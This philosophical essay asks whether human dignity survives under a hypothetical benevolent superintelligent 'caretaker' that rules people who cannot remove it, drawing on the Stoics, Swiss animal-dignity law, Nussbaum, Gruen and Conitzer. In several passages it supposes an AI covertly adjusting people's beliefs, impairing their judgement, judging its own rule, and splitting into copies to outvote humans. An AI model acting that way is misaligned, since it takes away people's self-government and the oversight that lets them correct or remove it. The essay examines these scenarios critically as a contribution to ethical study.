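The Stoics, who strongly influenced Kant, had to defend inner worth in a society full of slaves. Zeno of Citium founded the school in Athens around 300 BC. Its best-known Roman members include Seneca, a rich statesman who owned slaves, and Epictetus, a former slave. The Stoics held that a master who decides where a slave lives and works can't affect what matters most about the slave. If they were right, people under the caretaker need not fear for their worth. But by the same argument, slaves seem to have nothing to complain about.

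### From virtue to assent

The Stoics claim that only virtue is good. They call health, money and freedom "indifferent" because people can use them well or badly. It is natural to prefer health to illness, so health is a "preferred" indifferent, but nobody needs it to live well.

For the Stoics, virtue consists in judging correctly. When the mind receives an impression, it can accept it, reject it or suspend judgement. Suppose a master threatens to whip a slave unless he lies about a neighbour. It may strike him that a whipping is the worst thing that could happen to him. If he accepts this, he will probably lie, but if he decides that lying would be worse, he will refuse. Diogenes Laertius, in *The Cynics and Stoics*, reports that the Stoics counted knowing when to give or withhold assent as part of virtue.

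A master who can whip a slave still can't assent for him. In *The Works of Epictetus*, Epictetus imagines a tyrant threatening to chain him and replies that the tyrant can chain his leg, but not even Zeus can overcome his power of choice. If virtue is the only good and it depends on assent, no master can lower what matters in a person.

This conclusion covers both virtue and the capacity for it. The Stoics thought that hardly anyone had ever achieved virtue, but that everyone, slave or free, had the capacity for it. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Compassion*, describes this capacity as the source of human equality in Stoic thought.

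### What a slave can give a master

An earlier Stoic, Hecato, had asked whether a slave can confer a benefit on his master. Those who said no argued that a benefit is something the giver could have withheld. A slave who nurses his sick master has no right to refuse, so he is only doing his job and the master owes him nothing. Seneca replies in *On Benefits* that the giver's intention matters, not his status. He argues that subjects and soldiers have to obey too, yet everyone agrees they can benefit their king or general.

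Slaves also do things that nobody could have ordered them to do. During the siege of Grumentum, two slaves deserted to the enemy. When the city fell, they drove their former mistress through the streets, telling anyone who asked that she had been cruel and that they were taking her to be punished. They hid her outside the walls until the soldiers had calmed down, then submitted to her as slaves again, and she freed them both.

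Seneca concludes that slavery does not reach the whole person. A master buys and sells the body, but the mind "is its own master". He adds that slaves will not carry out orders against the state or take part in a crime. When a slave gives a master a benefit, he says, strictly speaking one human being receives it from another, rather than a master from a slave.

He also points out that masters have to give their slaves food and clothing, and that nobody calls these benefits. An education would be a benefit, because the master doesn't owe it. By the same reasoning, people under the caretaker need not regard their meals and medicine as favours, because whoever takes control of everything people live on owes them at least the necessities.

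Seneca argues more from luck in *On Master and Slave*, his 47th letter to his friend Lucilius. He tells a reader who has no master that the reader is young and may have one yet, since Croesus and Plato both became captives. He advises treating inferiors as you would want your betters to treat you. He also reminds the owner that the slave "has come from the same seeds" and will die the same death (translation from Sententiae Antiquae's *Human Fortune and Slavery*, 2023). These arguments give a superior mind less reason to respect people, since it would not come from the same seeds and might have no captivity to fear. The argument in *On Benefits* applies better to such a mind because it depends only on what a person can intend and do.

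In *The Golden Sayings of Epictetus*, Epictetus says that God is the father of human beings as well as of the gods, so nobody who took this in could think of themselves as base. In *The Discourses of Epictetus*, he calls each person a fragment of God. By contrast, he says, a donkey needs impressions in order to walk but doesn't understand how it uses them. If it did, it would be our equal, and would not be subject to us or carry our loads.

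Understanding how one uses impressions works as a threshold, and people meet it. If a creature that meets it should not be subjected to another, a caretaker that understands far more than people do still has no right to subject them.

### Whether Zeus is better than a good human being

Chrysippus, the third head of the school, wrote that Zeus is entitled to hold his head high because of the way he lives, and that all good people are equally entitled to do so, "since they are in nothing exceeded by Jupiter". Plutarch, a critic who was collecting Stoic contradictions, quotes this in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*. He objects that Chrysippus considers all virtuous acts equal, yet thinks it silly to praise someone for bravely enduring a fly bite. But Chrysippus can believe both, because a brave soldier has the same courage when a fly bites him as he has in battle, though only the battle gives anyone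 a reason to mention it.

Seneca agrees with Chrysippus. In his 73rd letter he asks how Jupiter is superior to a good man, and answers that Jupiter is good for longer. In the 53rd (*Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*), he puts the wise man ahead of a god in one respect, because a god is free from fear by nature, while the wise man has to achieve that freedom.

The Stoics had already considered a superior mind, since Zeus presumably knows much more than any human being. But they identified virtue with knowledge, which creates a difficulty. If knowing more makes one more virtuous, a superior mind would be better than the best of us.

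The Stoics could answer that virtue requires only knowledge of what is good and bad, held so firmly that one never assents rashly. Diogenes Laertius reports that they compared a person to a stick, which is either straight or crooked. A straight stick can't become straighter, and someone who judges well doesn't judge better by knowing more astronomy. Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that he will aim at health as long as he doesn't know what will happen, but would aim at illness if he knew he was fated to be ill. The extra knowledge changes which choice is right without making him a better person.

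That answer protects a perfectly virtuous human being, but the rest of us often assent rashly. A superior mind that never did so would exceed us in virtue, and we would share only the capacity with it. We also could not claim to rank above it on the grounds that we had built it. Seneca denies that a thing must be inferior to what it came from, and gives the example of the Rhine, which grows much larger than its source.

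Some Stoics might even have welcomed the caretaker. According to Diogenes Laertius, Chrysippus thought that only the wise are fit to be kings, and the Stoics defined kingship as rule that answers to nobody. But someone would first have to show that the caretaker was wise in their sense. Its success with hospitals and harvests would show only that it was good at providing things the Stoics considered indifferent.

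### Why oppose slavery, then?

Seneca says in the 47th letter that he doesn't want to discuss the large question of how Romans treat their slaves, and he never calls for an end to slavery. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Duties of Justice, Duties of Material Aid* that a consistent Stoic has no particular reason to object to it because, on the Stoic view, slavery and torture are no worse than poverty for someone who is truly free within, and poverty doesn't matter. In *Compassion*, she observes that Seneca still tells owners not to beat or sexually abuse their slaves, so he apparently thinks such treatment matters. She asks why he then objects to the cruelty but not to the institution.

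Nussbaum also doubts that the inner part of a person is as safe as the Stoics believed. Living conditions shape hope and will, and hunger or contempt can damage the capacity for choice itself if it starts early or goes on long enough. She thinks people who come through terrible treatment with their characters intact are exceptions, and that they very likely had good luck earlier, such as loving parents and enough to eat.

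Frederick Douglass's experience supports her. In 1834, when he was about sixteen, his owner sent him to work for Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer known for breaking slaves. Douglass wrote that after six months of whippings and overwork Covey had broken him "in body, soul, and spirit", and that he had lost even the wish to read. That August he fought back for nearly two hours, and Covey never whipped him again.

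In *My Bondage and My Freedom* (1855), Douglass concluded from the fight that a man without force "is without the essential dignity of humanity", which seems to flatly contradict Stoicism. He added that people can pity a helpless man but can't honour him, and that they don't pity him for long if he shows no sign of power.

But Douglass also says that the fight left him unafraid to die, and that this made him a free man in fact while he was still a slave in form. Epictetus could have written that, but Douglass recovered his inner freedom by fighting, and he didn't think inner freedom was enough. He escaped four years later and spent decades campaigning against slavery. Since he didn't think that slaves who never fought back deserved to be slaves, his remark about dignity seems to concern honour and self-respect more than worth.

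A Stoic could reply to Nussbaum that freedom is a preferred indifferent, something reasonable to seek for oneself and others. She answers that Stoics risked their lives for political liberty, and that such risks are hard to justify for something with no real value. The Stoics might add that Zeus gave people a natural concern for things like freedom, but many of their modern followers don't believe in Zeus or any other providence.

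The Stoics' better reply is that slavery is wrong because of what the master does, whatever the slave loses. Diogenes Laertius reports that they considered being a slave's master bad in itself. Epictetus reminds an owner who is angry with a slave that the man is his brother and also descends from Zeus. When the owner protests that he bought him, Epictetus replies that he is looking to the laws of the dead and not those of the gods. On this view, someone who treats an equal as property acts unjustly even if the slave's virtue doesn't suffer, which is a reason to condemn slavery itself as well as cruelty to slaves. But this view makes reforming the master seem as important as freeing the slave. We can't explain why the slave's freedom is urgent without admitting that losing it harms the slave.

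The Stoics could have admitted that slavery harms people without giving up the idea of inner worth. In a passage quoted in a review in Inference, Nussbaum credits them with urging us to recognise the "equal, and unconditional, worth of all human beings", but she rejects their further claim that nothing outside the will matters. Anyone who agrees with her can say that slavery did enslaved people terrible harm without reducing their worth.

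### Secure worth under the caretaker

The caretaker's supporters need to argue that its rule is just, not only that it leaves people's worth intact. If people had no reason to mind rule that left their worth intact, Douglass would have had no reason to mind Covey.

The caretaker differs enormously from a slaveholder because it doesn't own people, beat them or force them to work, but these differences don't settle the matter. In a discourse on freedom, Epictetus describes tame lions whose keepers feed them well. He says that the softer such a lion's life is, the more slavish it is, and that no lion with reason would choose such a life.

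Douglass's account suggests a further difficulty, because his power to resist depended partly on what slaveholders had to lose. Covey could have called the constable after the fight, and Douglass thought he kept quiet to protect his reputation as a slave-breaker. Slaveholders also needed their slaves' work, so they lost something when a slave refused. The caretaker needs nobody's work and has no such reputation to protect. People could refuse to cooperate with it and keep the firmness of will that Epictetus admired, but they would have little of the power that Douglass thought people honour.

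### A mind that could reach assent

Epictetus says that nobody can stop a person from assenting to a truth or force them to assent to a falsehood. He imagines someone objecting that a threat of death does force him, and replies that the man gives in because he has decided for himself that dying would be worse. This is a good answer to a tyrant, but a superior mind might not need threats. It might know someone well enough to predict which arguments and news would convince them.

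In *Contradictions of the Stoics*, Plutarch quotes Chrysippus as saying that God and the wise sometimes give people false impressions, wanting them to act on these but not assent to them, and that anyone who does assent does so out of their own weakness. Cicero reports that Chrysippus compared assent to the rolling of a cylinder, which needs a push to start but rolls because of its own shape. The comparison is less reassuring if whoever pushes knows the shape of every cylinder and chooses each push to suit, because the pusher then decides the outcome, as a conjurer decides which card a volunteer will pick.

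The Stoics recommended wariness, which Diogenes Laertius describes as a strong presumption against what merely seems probable at the moment. In a story he tells, King Ptolemy tricked the Stoic Sphaerus with wax pomegranates and announced that he had assented to a false impression. Sphaerus replied that he had assented only to the claim that it was reasonable to think they were pomegranates. People could treat what the caretaker told them with the same caution. This would save them from false certainty, but they could still be tricked, as Sphaerus was.

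A mind that ran medicine could also change a person's ability to judge. The Stoics could hardly call this impossible, since they believed that the soul is a kind of body. According to Diogenes Laertius, Cleanthes, the second head of the school, thought that virtue could never be lost, while Chrysippus thought that drunkenness or melancholy could take it away. Chrysippus was surely right, and if wine can impair judgement that much, a carefully designed drug could do more. So assent was safe partly because Roman masters were limited in what they could do to it. Steering someone's beliefs would leave them the capacity on which the Stoics based human worth, but destroying their ability to judge would remove it.

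Epictetus also drew confidence from his idea of God. He says that if God had given us a part of himself that anyone, even God, could compel, he would no longer be God or be caring for us as he ought. People could have no such confidence in a caretaker they had built themselves, but they could hold it to the same standard. It would fail that standard if it kept everyone content by adjusting their beliefs. This would be hard to detect, because the people whose beliefs it had adjusted might sincerely deny it.

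## Dignity ascribed to animals and other creatures of lower rank

Epictetus thought that a donkey would be our equal, and would no longer carry our loads, if it understood how it used its impressions. Donkeys, pets and zoo animals are the nearest existing parallel to people in the caretaker case, because they live under more capable beings whom they cannot remove, and some of their keepers treat them very well. Swiss law ascribes dignity to these animals.

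### Animal dignity in Swiss law

Switzerland added the dignity of living beings to its constitution in 1992. Article 120 of the current constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999) requires lawmakers to "take account of" that dignity when they regulate the use of genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. Lawmakers can do so and still decide against it. Article 7 uses stronger wording for people, whose dignity "must be respected and protected".

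Article 3 of Switzerland's *Animal Welfare Act of 16 December 2005*, in force since 2008, defines an animal's dignity as its inherent worth. People disregard this worth if they impose a "strain" on the animal that overriding interests do not justify. Strains include pain, suffering, harm, anxiety, humiliation, major interference with the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive instrumentalisation, which roughly means treating the animal as a mere tool.

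An animal's dignity can be violated without hurting the animal. Bolliger (2016) says in *Legal Protection of Animal Dignity in Switzerland* that Swiss law gives animals a moral value whether or not they can feel, and that no other country had anything like it. In *Dignity and Its Violation Examined Within the Context of Animal Ethics*, Humphreys imagines someone dressing up a monkey and leading it down a street on a chain to entertain tourists. The monkey might show no distress, but many people would still think something was wrong.

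### Weighing the dignity of a fish

*The Dignity of Kangal Fish* (Friedli and Binder 2020) explains the seven-step procedure Swiss officials use to decide whether a strain on an animal is justified. Officials first state the aim of the proposed treatment and collect the facts. They then ask whether the treatment would achieve the aim and whether something gentler would too. If the treatment passes both tests, they rate the strain on the animal from one to three stars and the interests in favour of the treatment from one to four, then compare the two.

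Only the worst strain on the animal and the most important interest in the treatment are compared, so mild strains never add up to a severe one. The interest must be one of society as a whole, such as health or scientific knowledge, or a basic right such as economic freedom. The treatment respects the animal's dignity only if the interest gets more stars than the strain.

Some patients with psoriasis or severe eczema relieve the itching by putting their arms or legs in a basin of Kangal fish, small fish that nibble dead skin. The fish have to be hungry to do this, they have nowhere to hide, and moving them in and out of the basin disturbs their social life. A study group at the Federal Food Safety and Veterinary Office (FSVO) also thought that the therapy instrumentalised the fish excessively, because people regarded them as a medicine. The group gave the strain on the fish two stars and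 the patients' relief three, so the therapy could go ahead.

A bar owner also wanted to keep kangal fish, in a footbath for his customers. His plan failed at the fourth step, because there are plenty of ways to amuse people in a bar without using animals. The canton turned him down, and a regional court rejected his appeal.

Animal dignity does sometimes stop people from doing what they want, but the therapy shows how much it allows. The officials concluded that hungry, excessively instrumentalised fish were being treated with dignity because the reason for using them was good enough, not that the patients' relief outweighed the dignity of the fish. Friedli and Binder explain that the scale for interests has a fourth star so that the procedure does not rule out every severe strain in advance. Apart from the practices that the legislature has banned outright, a sufficiently important interest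 could justify any treatment, however bad.

*Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity* (2024) argues that the Act undermines animals' dignity because it ensures that people can use them merely as a means. This seems too harsh, since the Act did keep some fish from being used in footbaths, but "dignity" in the Act gives animals much less protection than human dignity gives people.

### Dignity that nobody may weigh

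Article 1 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, says that human dignity is inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court does not let other interests outweigh it. Under the court's object formula, the state violates a person's dignity when it treats them as a mere object, and that finding decides the case against the state. When Swiss officials find that somebody has treated a fish as a mere object, the finding does not decide the case, because it is only the fifth of seven steps in their assessment.

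A being can therefore keep its dignity under a superior and still have only the weaker kind. People who are promised that they would keep their dignity under the caretaker learn little from the promise until they know whether the caretaker may weigh that dignity against other considerations.

Suppose the caretaker used the Swiss procedure to judge its own rule. It might count people's loss of the power to remove their rulers as a major interference with their abilities and give it three stars, the maximum. It would surely give four to the health of several billion people. The caretaker could then sincerely say that its rule respected human dignity.

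The fourth step, in which officials must ask whether a gentler alternative exists, might give people a better argument. The greater the strain, the more trouble and expense officials can expect people to accept for the alternative. Here the alternative is a caretaker that does the same work but that people can remove. If it would save nearly as many lives, permanent rule by the caretaker fails for the same reason as the footbath. But the caretaker itself would judge this, and it would also run the court that heard any appeal.

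### Plants, and how much dignity can shrink

Article 120 of the Swiss constitution covers plants too. In April 2008 the Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology, which advises the Swiss government, published *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*. A clear majority of its members thought living things count morally simply because they are alive. The whole committee agreed that it is wrong to harm plants arbitrarily. Its example was a farmer who has mown grass for his animals and, on his way home, cuts the heads off wild flowers for no reason. Most members thought he does something bad to the flowers, while a minority thought he only reveals a bad attitude.

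The report left people free to do nearly everything they already did with plants. Most members accepted any use of plants that served human self-preservation, as long as it was appropriate and cautious. They also accepted genetic modification if the plants could still reproduce and adapt.

The report still met a good deal of ridicule. According to Improbable Research's *Dignity and intelligence of plants* (2015), the 2008 Ig Nobel Peace Prize, a spoof award, went to the committee and "the citizens of Switzerland". Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Plants Are People Too* (2008) criticized the report as another step in undermining belief in the unique moral worth of human life. Giving plants a weak dignity doesn't take anything away from people, but the critics have a point about the word, because someone who gets used to a dignity that any decent reason can override may start to think of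 human dignity that way.

When the molecular biologist Beat Keller wanted to test genetically modified wheat that resists a fungus, he had to debate plant dignity with university ethicists and then defend the trial in his application to the government, according to a press report in First Things' *Yes, But Is it Good for the Wheat?* (2011). He called it "one more constraint" on his research. The University of Zurich dates the first of his field trials to 2008, so the constraint added time and paperwork but did not protect the wheat from the experiment.

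Dignity can evidently be so weak that it forbids little except pointless destruction. People under the caretaker would gain almost nothing from such dignity, because a well-meaning caretaker wouldn't harm them pointlessly anyway.

The ECNH also discussed why plants should count for less than animals. One view was that a being's interests matter more the closer its complexity is to that of humans. Critics asked why complexity should matter morally, and defenders usually replied that more complex beings are better able to perceive harm. If complexity itself matters, there is no obvious reason to stop at the human level, and a superior mind's interests would count for more than ours.

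### A dignity for each kind of creature

Nussbaum's account of animal dignity doesn't depend on rank. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which Humphreys quotes, she rejects Kant's view that dignity rests on rationality and argues that animals are capable of a "dignified existence". Such an existence includes food and exercise, freedom from pain and fear, the company of other creatures, and the freedom to act in ways characteristic of the species. She sees waste and tragedy in the life of an animal that has the basic ability to do something important and good but never gets the chance.

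On this account, a bear has the dignity of a bear, regardless of how intelligent the people around it are. Likewise, the existence of a superior mind would not affect human dignity. Whether the caretaker would violate that dignity depends on what belongs to a characteristically human life. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes taking part in political choices, so a life without political participation would fall short even with excellent medical care.

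Nussbaum's list includes only the abilities that we judge to be important and good, not everything typical of how members of a species live. She therefore has to argue that self-government is valuable, and can't settle the question by pointing to its place in human nature. This also weakens the objection that most people in history lived under rulers they couldn't remove, and that their lives were as characteristically human as ours.

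The philosopher Lori Gruen shares Nussbaum's sense that something is wrong with distorting the lives of creatures we control, but has doubts about basing dignity on natural functions. In the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), Gruen says that we deny others their dignity when we impose our tastes on them, try to change what they do, and prevent them from controlling their own lives. Zookeepers do this when they stop animals from behaving in ways that visitors find disgusting. She thinks this is wrong even if it causes no obvious suffering. We dignify animals when we recognise "that their lives are theirs to live". Loder (2016) also looks beyond the species, and finds dignity in individual animals that act out of character for their kind.

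Gruen also discusses an opponent, Alasdair Cochrane, who argues that most animals can't form or revise plans for their lives. He concludes that restricting their freedom doesn't harm them in the way it harms people, so captivity without pain is not objectionable. Gruen replies that this sets the standard for autonomy too high. Animals choose their companions, save tools for later and deceive each other, so it makes sense to say they direct their own lives.

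Cochrane may be right about hens. But he says that most human beings have a fundamental interest in pursuing their own plans and not having a way of life forced on them. So even a philosopher who would allow the most comfortable zoo for animals would object to putting people in one.

The caretaker's rule resembles a zoo but may not fully meet Gruen's definition of captivity, a condition in which a normally functioning adult is confined, controlled, and dependent on those in control for basic needs. People under the caretaker are dependent, and it controls much of what happens to them, but it is not described as confining them or choosing their friends, religion or hobbies. The more decisions it left to them, the weaker Gruen's objection would be.

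People could also grow more dependent on their caretaker. After a few generations, perhaps nobody would know how to run a hospital, and people would be like animals born in captivity that would die if released. Gruen accepts that such animals must stay captive, but she thinks their keepers should reduce the injuries to their dignity and stop breeding new captives. By the same reasoning, a caretaker ought to make sure each generation learns enough to manage without it, even if it never expects them to have to.

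### Whether the victim has to understand

Gruen borrows an example from Suzanne Cataldi, who saw a bear in a frilly apron pushing a toy pram around the ring of the Moscow Circus. According to Humphreys, watching the circus's bears made Cataldi uncomfortable. The bear with the pram presumably had no idea what an apron or a pram meant, so one might think it couldn't have been insulted. The Blog of the APA's *Is Dehumanizing Animals Possible?* (2018) takes this view, arguing that we can put animals in humiliating positions but can't humiliate them, because humiliation attacks someone's humanity, including their self-respect and social recognition.

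Humphreys answers that people can humiliate an animal by degrading it, whether or not the animal feels ashamed. She adds that we think people can degrade someone with a severe mental disability who doesn't understand the idea of dignity. Humphreys and Cataldi both say that having dignity is different from wanting it. *Valuing Animals as They Are* similarly calls dressing animals in ridiculous costumes and shaming dogs on the internet "dignitary wrongs", even if the animals feel no worse.

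The comparison with disabled people shows that a victim doesn't always have to understand an insult, but not that the bear is a victim. One could say about the circus what the minority of the Swiss committee said about the flowers, that the audience's attitude is bad but the bear suffers no further wrong. Humphreys concedes that we may not need the concept of dignity here, since the bear's interests and natural way of life already explain why the act is wrong.

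People in the care of a superior mind would understand their position, which in one way makes it worse. A well-fed bear doesn't wonder whether it should run its own affairs. The philosopher Avishai Margalit defines humiliation as having sound reason to consider one's self-respect injured, so only a being with self-respect can be humiliated. But unlike a bear dressed in an apron, people could tell their caretaker which arrangements they find degrading, and a well-meaning caretaker would presumably change many of them.

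A superior mind might also treat people in ways whose meaning they didn't understand, just as the bear doesn't understand the apron. It might find some of our habits comic and arrange our lives to bring them out. If the bear's inability to understand the joke means that the circus doesn't wrong it, then this treatment wouldn't wrong us either. Many people would find that hard to accept, which is some reason to doubt the argument about the bear.

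### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer reverses the roles and imagines humans who somehow have to serve ants, doing what the ants would want by their own concepts. He presents several versions as memoirs by the humans. In the first, people loyally build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they don't know what to do when the colonies start dying. In another, they colonise the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but the ants stay on earth because the Ant Hill is sacred and nobody may alter it. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light.

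Conitzer uses the stories to ask whether people could sensibly direct a superintelligent AI, and concludes that none of the arrangements is completely satisfactory. The ants would be the highest beings in the galaxy if rank depended only on who serves whom, but they give no orders, can't refuse the spaceship, and don't know that the Council exists. A superior mind could likewise devote itself entirely to human beings and still leave them with very little say.

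The sacred Ant Hill resembles a dignity that nobody may weigh against anything else. The ants can therefore never have a slightly different hill on another planet, even if they would have liked one. This suggests that absolute protection can restrict the beings it protects if they have no part in deciding what it covers.

Conitzer expects his readers to lament the humans' subservience to ants, though he takes no position on whether a superintelligent AI should be free. Anyone who feels that waiting on ants is beneath human beings probably believes that greater ability brings higher rank. They would then find it awkward to deny that a superior mind outranks them.

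Unlike ants, people can ask what the Council is doing. Conitzer considers that a superintelligent AI might be only somewhat ahead of us, so that people could still contribute usefully to decisions with a lot of effort and help. He sees no good reason to be confident of this, and suspects that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. On those matters, even a caretaker that wanted to consult people could only guess what they would have said if they had understood.

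## Whether a new superior lowers those beneath it

Someone who feels that serving ants is beneath them is treating rank as a place in an order. People can lose their place without anything happening to them. But rank also brings entitlements, which can stay the same when the order changes. The claim that a superior mind would "lower" humanity could therefore mean, among other things, that humans would have a lower place in the order or that they would lose entitlements.

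### One superior among a hundred

Suppose 100 people share a single rank, with 900 animals below them and nobody above. Then one superior being arrives, and everyone agrees that it ranks above the people.

One way to measure the effect is to count how many beings stand above each person. That number rises from zero to one, and the group drops from first place to second. Nobody drops relative to anyone else in the group, since each person still has 99 equals.

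Another way to measure rank is by the share of other beings who stand below. Before the superior arrived, each person outranked 900 of the 999 others, or 90.1%, and now each outranks 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Breeding another 900 animals would more than reverse this tiny drop, raising the share to 94.7%. People can't raise their dignity by breeding animals, so this measure can't be the right one.

Counting the beings above a person has a similar problem if the newcomer is a computer program. The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines a "fission-fusion monster", a mind that is one individual on Monday, splits into a thousand copies on Tuesday and merges again on Wednesday. The number of beings above each person would rise from one to a thousand and fall back within two days, and it is hard to believe that anyone's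 dignity would change with it. We could count ranks instead, since all the copies have the same rank, but then the only change is that humanity moves from first to second.

The newcomer's arrival alone changes almost none of people's entitlements. Before it, each person was safe from assault, could get a hearing in court and had one vote in a hundred. If the newcomer settles on a distant hill and ignores them, they keep all of this. They lose only what they were entitled to because they ranked highest.

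### What a superior must take and what it can leave

Waldron mentions a scene in the 1957 film *The Bridge on the River Kwai*. Colonel Nicholson, a British officer in a Japanese prison camp, insists that the laws of war exempt him and his officers from manual labour, although the captors may put his private soldiers to work. Suppose a captured British general arrives at the camp. The general takes precedence over Nicholson on formal occasions and may take command of the prisoners, but Nicholson remains exempt from manual labour.

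A rank carries three kinds of entitlement: precedence (going first or having the last word), authority (a share in governing), and protections, which include bodily safety and a fair hearing. A being of higher rank necessarily takes precedence over those beneath it, but it takes away their authority only if it rules, and it can leave their protections intact.

Precedence is a positional good, a term that Fred Hirsch introduced in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* but never clearly defined. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as paintings by Old Masters and undiscovered tourist destinations. The economist Robert Frank defines positional goods differently, but he notes that the top places in any ranking are "fixed inescapably by the laws of simple arithmetic". A superior being can't create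 a second first place, however kind it is. It could let people go ahead of it, but their precedence would depend on its courtesy.

Authority is positional too, though less strictly. If the newcomer joins the 100 people as one more voter, each person's share of the vote falls only from 1% to 0.99%. If it rules alone, their share falls to zero. But if the newcomer can copy itself, people could lose nearly all their authority even under a rule that treats everyone as an equal. A thousand copies with one vote each would cast 1,000 of the 1,100 votes, or 91%. Schwitzgebel points out that such a mind could divide tactically to get its favourite candidate elected.

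Protections are mostly not positional, because one person's safety from assault doesn't use up anybody else's. But Tyssedal also discusses a rival definition by the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, on which a good is positional if its value to you depends on your place in its distribution. One of their examples is legal representation. Your lawyer is worth less to you if your opponent hires a better one. So if your neighbour had a superior mind to argue his case and you didn't, your right to a hearing would be the same but would do you less good.

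Vlastos, quoted by Waldron, denied that the privileges of first-class citizenship became trivial when everyone got them, even though they stopped being a mark of distinction. This helps explain why most protections survive the arrival of a superior. Vlastos was thinking of privileges that spread to people lower down, but the same reasoning applies when somebody appears higher up, because freedom from arbitrary arrest was never valuable mainly as a distinction.

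### Superiority without rule, and rule without superiority

The caretaker is more capable than people and also rules them. To see which of these matters, we can imagine each without the other. In the table, "rules" means governing people who cannot remove the ruler, since elected governments rule in a weaker sense. The dictator in the table means well, as the caretaker does.

| | Rules | Does not rule |
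|---|---|---|
| **Superior mind** | The caretaker | A hermit mind that leaves people alone |
| **No more capable than people** | A human dictator | People governing themselves |

None of the six positions implies that dignity falls when people govern themselves with no superior mind present. The next table covers the other three cases. "Falls" means that people lose some of the standing itself, rather than keeping it while a ruler fails to honour it.

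| Position | Dignity falls under | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal noble rank | The caretaker and the dictator | A say in public affairs is an incident of the rank, and both rulers take it away. The hermit takes nothing. |
| Highest species | The caretaker and the hermit | Humanity is no longer the greatest kind of being on earth. A dictator belongs to the species, so its stature is safe, though he denies his subjects equal status. |
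| Middle rank beneath God and angels | None of them | People ranked below greater minds all along, and neither a machine nor a tyrant can change a place that God assigned. |
| Kantian worth | None of them | It rests on the capacity for morality. A ruler can violate it but not reduce it. |
| Stoic inner worth | None of them | No ruler can assent on a person's behalf. This holds only while the ruler leaves people's power of judgement intact. |
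| Dignity of lower creatures | None of them | It never depended on being highest. A ruler can still violate it, for instance by preventing people from living a characteristically human life. |

The hermit lowers people only on Kateb's view. If the hermit had been living undetected on the sea bed since last year, humanity would already have lost its stature without feeling any different. Kateb could accept this, since a city can stop having the world's tallest building before anyone there hears that a taller one has been built elsewhere. But a loss that nobody could notice, and that changed nothing anyone could do, seems much less serious than the loss of dignity people usually worry about.

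On Waldron's view, superiority by itself does not damage dignity, and a dictator of average intelligence would take away the same incident of rank as the caretaker. But the dictator's subjects can object that he is no better at governing than they are, which undermines his claim to be in charge. People under the caretaker can't make this objection, so they need an argument that works even against a ruler who governs better than they would.

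*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes how superiority might even give a being the right to rule. Adults run democratic institutions that are too complicated for some cognitively disabled people, and they legally exclude children. By the same reasoning, greatly enhanced beings might have the right to replace our political arrangements with more sophisticated ones that we couldn't effectively take part in. If so, the hermit could rightfully become the caretaker whenever it liked. But adults who exclude children from voting aren't dismantling a democracy that the children were already running. The hermit would be replacing working institutions at the expense of people competent to use them.

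### Heights and thresholds

The best argument that rank must be comparative is that a high rank has to be higher than some other rank. Waldron himself explains high statuses such as royalty by contrast with low ones such as slavery and bankruptcy. If humans rank high because they are above other animals, the same scale should allow for beings above humans. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, make this point about *moral status*, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. If we think humans have a higher moral status than animals because of our superior cognitive abilities, we should be open to the possibility that beings with better abilities would have a higher status than ours.

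This is a good argument against anyone who is sure that nothing could rank above a human being, but it doesn't show that we would fall if something did. A hill that stands 300 metres above the plain is still that high after a mountain rises behind it, although it is no longer the highest point. A thing can be high even when something else is higher, as long as there is something below it.

The best argument that a new superior would not lower those beneath it is that their status depends on passing a threshold, which they would still pass. Someone who passes a driving test may drive on public roads, and a racing driver's greater skill doesn't take that permission away. Clarke and Savulescu discuss a similar case about moral status, which comes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. His "superchimp" is a chimpanzee that acquires the mind of a ten-year-old child, perhaps through gene editing. Intuitively,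 we would owe it what we owe a ten-year-old, and no child's standing would fall as a result.

Ordinary chimpanzees living beside a superchimp are in the position that people would be in beside a superior mind. The superchimp outclasses them completely, but their keepers still owe them the same food, space and company as before. If its presence doesn't lower their standing, it is hard to see why a superior mind would lower ours.

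There might be more than one threshold, though. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that people who base moral status on respect are committed to a higher threshold for radically enhanced persons. Critics of such views can reasonably ask why reason should raise persons above animals but never raise anything further. But a higher threshold would not put us back below the one we have passed, just as one driver's qualifying to drive lorries does not invalidate everyone else's car licence.

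Each argument is right about some of a rank's entitlements. A rank includes some entitlements that depend on who else is there, such as being first, and others that may require only having passed a threshold, such as being safe from assault. So it is a mistake to ask whether rank as such is comparative.

### Three routes to a standing above the human

So far the example has assumed that the newcomer ranks higher. In the blog post *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel (writing as eschwitz) describes three ways a being might really come to matter more than humans do.

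A superior being might have much more of something that already counts toward moral standing. If standing depends on the capacity for pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than any human might deserve greater weight. The same could be true of a being with vastly superior reason, or one that flourished far more richly in friendship, work and play. But as Schwitzgebel recognizes, we don't reason this way about each other. We give moody people no extra consideration for feeling more joy and suffering than calm people do. Plausibly, a certain level of the relevant quality is enough for full standing, and a being far above that level would still be our equal. To be more than our equal, it would need so much more of the quality that the difference became one of kind, or so much that its interests weighed more in practice even though its formal status was the same.

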